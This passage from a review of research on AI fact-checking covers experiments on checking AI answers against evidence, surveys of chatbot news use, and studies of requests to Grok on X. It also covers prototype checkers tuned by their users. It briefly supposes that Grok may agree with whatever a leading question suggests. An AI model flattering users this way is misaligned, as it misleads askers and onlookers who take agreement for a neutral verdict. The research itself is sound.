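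Giving people the evidence is a gentler remedy. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of checking an AI's answers. Their 162 participants examined 15 answers supposedly extracted by an AI from articles about endangered animals, such as a study's location or findings. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third read an AI explanation.

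This task differs from judging an online claim because participants only had to check the answer against the article, not decide whether the article itself was true. The researchers also chose unfamiliar topics, which left little room for prior beliefs or politics to affect judgments.

Average accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups. How often people accepted the AI's answers did, at 71.5% with the article, 64.7% with the paragraphs and 86.5% with the explanation, when the ideal was about 70%. Combining those figures with overall accuracy gives approximate rates for right and wrong answers separately:

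| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Seconds per correct judgment | 46 | 33 | 25 |

People caught twice as many errors with the paragraphs as with the explanation, but they also rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 2% with the explanation. Irons and colleagues suggest that people rejected an answer when the paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm it. This fits their finding that the full article helped most with answers that summarised several points.

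The explanations were close to a worst case. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. It sometimes pointed out an error anyway. An AI instructed to look for mistakes would presumably have helped people catch more than 40% of them.

Offering evidence alongside an explanation has had mixed results. In Si and colleagues' experiment, adding the passages raised accuracy on the claims the AI got wrong only from 35% to 43%, which could be chance, and checking took 2.7 minutes a claim. The larger experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* was more encouraging. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers that came with clickable sources or inconsistent explanations.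 Warren and colleagues, who gave everyone the evidence documents, found that explanations did not increase over-reliance. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that summarises their experiment, participants often used the documents to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. Their two short documents are easier to use for this than Si and colleagues' ten passages of nearly 200 words each.

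Berger and colleagues propose hiding the AI's verdict from the people who judge. One person and the AI each answer independently. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. In their reanalysis, this was 4.5 percentage points more accurate on average than giving one person the AI's advice. Unlike showing both sides, the procedure lost accuracy when the AI was wrong, by 11.9 points. It gained 10.4 points when the AI was right, because the second person sided with the AI far more readily than people who had to abandon their own answer. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. The procedure needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, which a hospital or a newsroom might arrange but someone scrolling through posts alone cannot.

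## AI fact-checking in everyday use and in prototype tools

Participants in an experiment get a verdict whether they want one or not, but in everyday use people decide whether to ask, which claims to ask about, how to word the question and whether to accept the answer. They can also try a second chatbot or argue with the first. Researchers have studied these choices mainly through surveys and the public questions that people ask Grok on X.

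### How many people ask

In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a survey of 1,000 American adults in March 2026, about 24% said they used chatbots to fact-check something they had seen online or heard from someone, and about 8% to gather information to win an argument. Roughly 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics.

Fewer people say they get news from chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports an August 2025 survey of 5,153 adults, in which 2% got news this way often, 7% sometimes, 16% rarely and 75% never. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13% used chatbots to get news and about four in ten used them to search for information. The two surveys presented their answers differently, so they don't establish that the habit is growing. People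 who ask a chatbot about a rumour also may not count that as getting news.

In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, a third of people who got news from chatbots said they generally had difficulty telling what was true, while 24% found it easy and 42% were not sure. About half said they at least sometimes saw news from chatbots that they thought was inaccurate. That figure is hard to interpret because people can only report the errors they noticed, and some of what they took for errors may have been correct answers that contradicted a false belief.

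### Questions to Grok on X

X keeps a public record of what people ask Grok, with more detail than surveys can provide. Renault and colleagues found that "is this true" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after X introduced it. Three teams have estimated what share of messages to Grok are requests for fact-checking: Renault and colleagues; Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*; and Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*.

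| | Period in 2025 | Interactions covered | Share that were fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | February to September | All with Grok and Perplexity | 7.6% |
| Bobek and colleagues | March to May | Sample of 169,137 with Grok | 17.8% |
| Mei and colleagues | August to November | Sample of 41,735 with Grok | 21.7% |

Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. For example, Renault's team counted only English-language requests, while the other two teams used AI models to sort conversations in many languages. Mei's team also could put one conversation in several categories.

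In the sample that Wack and Warren collected in January and February 2026, 89.8% of the answered requests concerned a stated fact. About 5% asked whether a picture or video was authentic, and 4.6% asked whether someone had said the words attributed to them. War and politics were the most common identifiable topics, at about 15% of posts each, but the keyword method could not assign a topic to 41% of the posts.

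People usually ask Grok to verify a post hours after it appears, and the verdict mostly reaches the person who asked and a few others in the same thread. Bobek and colleagues found that the median request for verification came six hours after the original post. Half of Grok's replies of all kinds had 44 views or fewer. Mei and colleagues found that replies had a median of 20 views after 48 hours, compared with about 39,000 for the posts that started the conversations.

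Whether people come back matters because regular users have a chance to learn how reliable the answers are. Bobek and colleagues report that 76.8% of users asked Grok something only once and that 1.46% asked five times or more. The true share of one-time users must be lower, because the study used a random sample of replies, in which a person who had asked ten questions might appear only once.

### Which side asks, and which bot

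Renault and colleagues report that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. In an experiment by He and colleagues, most liberals and conservatives similarly picked the chatbot that searched their own side's media. But the users on X may have had other reasons for their choice. Grok belongs to the platform, and people may copy the requests they see in threads.

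Grok and Perplexity often give different answers, so the choice of bot matters. On posts that both had rated, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other false. Both bots matched human fact-checkers only a little over half the time, but versions of Grok that the researchers used through its developer interface did better. The two bots may now agree more often. When Wack and Warren gave a sample of early 2026 posts to Perplexity's search model, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This comparison leaves out posts that Grok rated mixed and those that Perplexity could not resolve, which makes agreement easier.

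Agreement probably drops most during breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found inaccurate and conflicting verdicts from Grok while AI-generated footage of strikes and recycled war pictures were flooding X. Full Fact found the same weakness in several chatbots during the war with Iran in 2026.

When two chatbots disagree, people can pick the answer they prefer. Suppose a claim is false, a user hopes it is true, and two chatbots are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The first chatbot will wrongly answer "true" 20% of the time. If the user asks the second whenever the first says "false", they will get a "true" from one of them 36% of the time. Asking a second chatbot is sensible, but it is a mistake to do so only after an unwelcome answer and then forget the first one.

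Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other research. Participants' responses split along party lines when they knew a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. So a bot's reputation affects both whether people ask for its verdicts and how they receive them. But the researchers chose the claims, and people who seek out Grok's verdict may respond differently from people who are shown it.

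### Asking in order to win

Many people who use Grok are already in an argument. Mei and colleagues classed 18.9% of the conversations as attempts to support the user's own argument, compared with 21.7% that involved fact-checking. These users often began with phrases like "am I not right that", and some steered Grok step by step. One asked it to explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together", then asked why the saying was relevant to the people mentioned in Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book.

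If Grok tends to agree with what a question suggests, its agreement with a leading question is weak evidence, because it would have agreed with many false claims too. Onlookers who see only the answer may mistake it for a neutral verdict.

The Verasight survey gives a more flattering picture, with three times as many people mentioning fact-checking as winning arguments. The two sources cover different people and settings, since most chatbot users do not post on X and a private chat has no audience to impress. People may also be reluctant to tell a pollster that they use a chatbot to win arguments.

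*Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) suggests that involving Grok can also make corrections less likely to draw personal attacks. The study compared 50 corrections that people had written themselves with 50 that involved Grok, on subjects such as vaccines and election fraud. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections (72%) had drawn at least one personal attack, while none of the corrections involving Grok had.

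The contrast is striking, but the two kinds of correction are not fully comparable. A reply that only asked Grok whether a claim was true could count as a correction through Grok, and a question is less likely to offend than a flat contradiction. Every correction in the sample had received at least one reply, but when the correction was a question to Grok, that reply may have been Grok's own answer. Some of these exchanges, with only a few dozen views each, may have drawn no attacks because so few people read them.

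### When Grok disagrees

Mei and colleagues found that users debated with Grok in 13.5% of the conversations studied and criticised it in 7.9%, about twice the share that contained praise (3.9%). Of the conversations in which users criticised Grok, 78% were also debates.

Some users objected by citing evidence that Grok had missed, often about recent events, and Grok sometimes apologised and changed its answer. Others called Grok a mouthpiece for Elon Musk, whose company developed it, or accused it of left-wing bias and of repeating the mainstream media, often after it had rejected a conspiracy theory. Frequently, Grok did not change its answers and repeated its reasons.

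Users who liked Grok's answers drew the opposite conclusion. Some tested it with questions they thought they knew the answer to, and praised it as a defender of the truth when it agreed with them. As the theory section explained, this test works badly when the user's own belief is wrong.

These debates are the clearest sign outside the laboratory that people resist unwelcome verdicts, but they cannot show how common resistance is. Most of Grok's replies (56.9%) got no reply, and a user who says nothing may have accepted the verdict, rejected it or never come back to read it. The debates also cannot show that people scrutinize unwelcome verdicts more closely than welcome ones, because someone who welcomes a verdict has little reason to reply, even if they checked its sources just as carefully.

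### Do people check what they doubt or what they hope is true?

An AI fact-checker that is always right can still leave users with a distorted picture if they choose badly which claims to check. Suppose a reader believes 20 false rumours, ten that flatter their own party and ten that flatter the other. If they ask only about the rumours that flatter the other party and believe the answers, they will still hold ten false beliefs, all in favour of their own side.

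The best evidence on such choices comes from ordinary fact-checking websites. In *Who Does Not Benefit from Fact-checking Websites?*, Tanaka, Inuzuka and colleagues (2023) asked 506 people whether they believed various news items about COVID-19, then observed which links to fact-checks they clicked. A correction could change a participant's belief only if they had believed the story in the first place. The researchers compared the number of clicks on such corrections with a mathematical baseline and found that 43% of participants selectively avoided them. These participants kept 93% of their false beliefs. People who thought more reflexively and less deliberately were more likely to be in this group.

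Fact-checking websites commonly list headlines with a "false" label and put the reasons behind a link, so readers know before they click whether the article will contradict them. People who ask a chatbot don't know what it will say, so they cannot avoid unwelcome verdicts in the same way. They can still avoid risky questions, choose a chatbot they expect to agree with them, or skip the explanation once they have seen the verdict. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, some participants could open AI checks with one click, but on average they opened only about half of them.

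Later evidence about AI is only suggestive. Renault and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans than on posts by Democrats. The idea that people check their opponents could explain the Democrats' requests but not the Republicans', though many Republicans may have hoped to see an ally confirmed. Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, so users on both sides may have been asking about posts that looked doubtful. The abstract does not include how many posts by each party these users had seen, which would also affect what they asked about.

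Wack and Warren treat a request to Grok as a sign of doubt. Of the 19,042 posts on which Grok answered "true" or "false", it answered "true" for 51.4%, and the share was between 49% and 59% in every named topic. Wack and Warren conclude that users are about as likely to doubt something accurate as something inaccurate. If so, correct "true" verdicts could do a lot of good, especially as professional fact-checkers seldom publish them. Only 8% of the verdicts were "true" in a collection of fact-checks from 39 organisations that Wack and Warren analysed.

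But people may ask "is this true?" for reasons other than doubt. A user may be delighted by a post and want to be sure before sharing it, or may be mocking the person who wrote it. Wack and Warren used an AI model to sort the requests, and it classed 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question. Leaving those out barely changed the share of true posts, but it did not separate users who hoped a post was true from those who doubted it.

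The share of true posts also cannot show whether users were undecided or already had a view. It would be about 50% if every user had been undecided about a claim that was as likely to be true as false, and almost every verdict would then settle an open question. It would also be about 50% if half the users had been nearly sure that their claim was true, the other half nearly sure that theirs was false, and both groups usually right. Almost every verdict would then confirm what the user already thought.

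The available evidence does not show what users believed before they asked. A user who thanks Grok for a "false" verdict may have changed their mind or may have already believed the claim was false. Wack and Warren did not observe whether users accepted the answers, and Bobek and colleagues did not capture how far users trusted them. The public record also omits private use, including the separate chats with Grok that users can open from a button on X posts. Surveys do cover private use, but they ask about general habits, and people cannot reliably recall how sure they were of a rumour before they looked it up. To measure prior belief, researchers would have to ask people for a quick estimate of how likely the claim is to be true when they submit a question, before the answer appears.

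### A checker with adjustable sources

Two research prototypes record some of what the reader thinks, because they use it to produce the verdict. In 2018, Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues, in *Believe it or not*, described a system that lets users correct its reasoning. It works in four steps:

1. The user enters a claim, and the system finds news articles about it.
2. One model estimates from each headline whether the article supports or denies the claim.
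3. A second model combines these positions into a probability that the claim is true. It gives more weight to sources that supported true claims and denied false ones in its training data.
4. The user can move a slider to change any article's position or any source's reputation, and the probability changes at once.

Both models were correct about 70% of the time. The team tested the system on five claims with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first experiment, 113 people judged the claims, some with the model's estimates for each article and some without. The estimates were badly wrong for two of the claims. For a false story that the golfer Tiger Woods had failed a drug test, the model misclassified 80% of the headlines, apparently because it had learned to associate his name with articles that supported a different claim. People made larger errors when they saw more incorrect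 estimates.

In the second experiment, 109 people saw all the estimates, and about half of them could move the sliders. All participants earned or lost up to 20 points per claim, depending on whether they were right and how confident they were. People with sliders scored 1.7 points more per claim on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They tended to do better on the three claims where the system was less accurate. On the two claims where the system was right, the weaker performers with sliders did worse than the weaker performers without them.

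Participants who moved the sliders scored no better than those who had sliders but didn't use them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people learned from the sliders to question the system, which all participants had been told was only 70% accurate. That would explain why the benefit appeared mainly when the system was wrong. Participants gave no judgment before using the sliders, so it is unclear from the experiment whether they were correcting the system's mistakes or making it agree with their own opinions.

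A simplified version of the calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose an article that supports the claim adds its weight to the log-odds, and one that denies the claim subtracts its weight. Two reputable sources deny a claim and an obscure one supports it. A user who is 70% sure the claim is true decides that the reputable sources must be biased and that the obscure one is brave.

| | Position | Original weight | Weight after the user's changes |
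|---|---|---|---|
| Reputable source A | Denies | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Reputable source B | Denies | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Obscure source | Supports | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Resulting probability | | 18% | 73% |

If the original weights were sound and the articles were new to the user, belief in the claim should fall from 70% to 34%. But if the user treats the revised 73% as new evidence, belief rises to 86%, because the user has counted their own opinion twice, once in the sliders and once in their starting belief.

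Adjusting the sliders is legitimate when the user has information the system lacks, such as a source's history of publishing hoaxes, but not when the user marks a source down only because it denies the claim. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "self-constructed echo chambers", in which users manipulate correct results to suit their bias.

### A checker trained on its user

The second prototype learns only from its user. In *Exploring the Use of Personalized AI for Identifying Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahanbakhsh, Katsis and colleagues, 2023), participants judged the accuracy of tweets in a feed. An AI trained on each person's judgments predicted whether that person would find other tweets accurate, and it updated its predictions as they judged more. The team imagined such a tool pointing out posts that its user would probably find inaccurate, or prompting the user to think again before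 sharing one.

In the study, participants saw the AI's predictions for some tweets but not others. Their judgments shifted towards the predictions they saw, and this influence grew over time. It disappeared when participants gave reasons for their judgments. Agreement with the AI did not make them more confident.

Under Bayes' rule, the predictions should have had almost no influence. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out that this AI offers nothing beyond what the user already knows. Given the user's own views, the AI is about as likely to predict that they will find a tweet accurate when the tweet is false as when it is true, so the prediction's likelihood ratio is close to 1. The prediction might help a hurried reader by reminding them of judgments they had made more carefully. Participants were right not to gain confidence when the AI agreed with them, but they still let it change their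 answers.

The AI's influence can also reinforce itself. Suppose someone wrongly judges several posts about a vaccine to be accurate. The AI predicts that they will accept the next one, they agree, and their answer becomes training data for later predictions. The predictions then look increasingly accurate, partly because the user has been following them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also consider showing the predictions to a user's friends, so that one person's warnings could cover many more posts. If friends saw warnings on 50 similar posts, all 50 would reflect one person's opinion, which the software had extended to posts that person might never have read.
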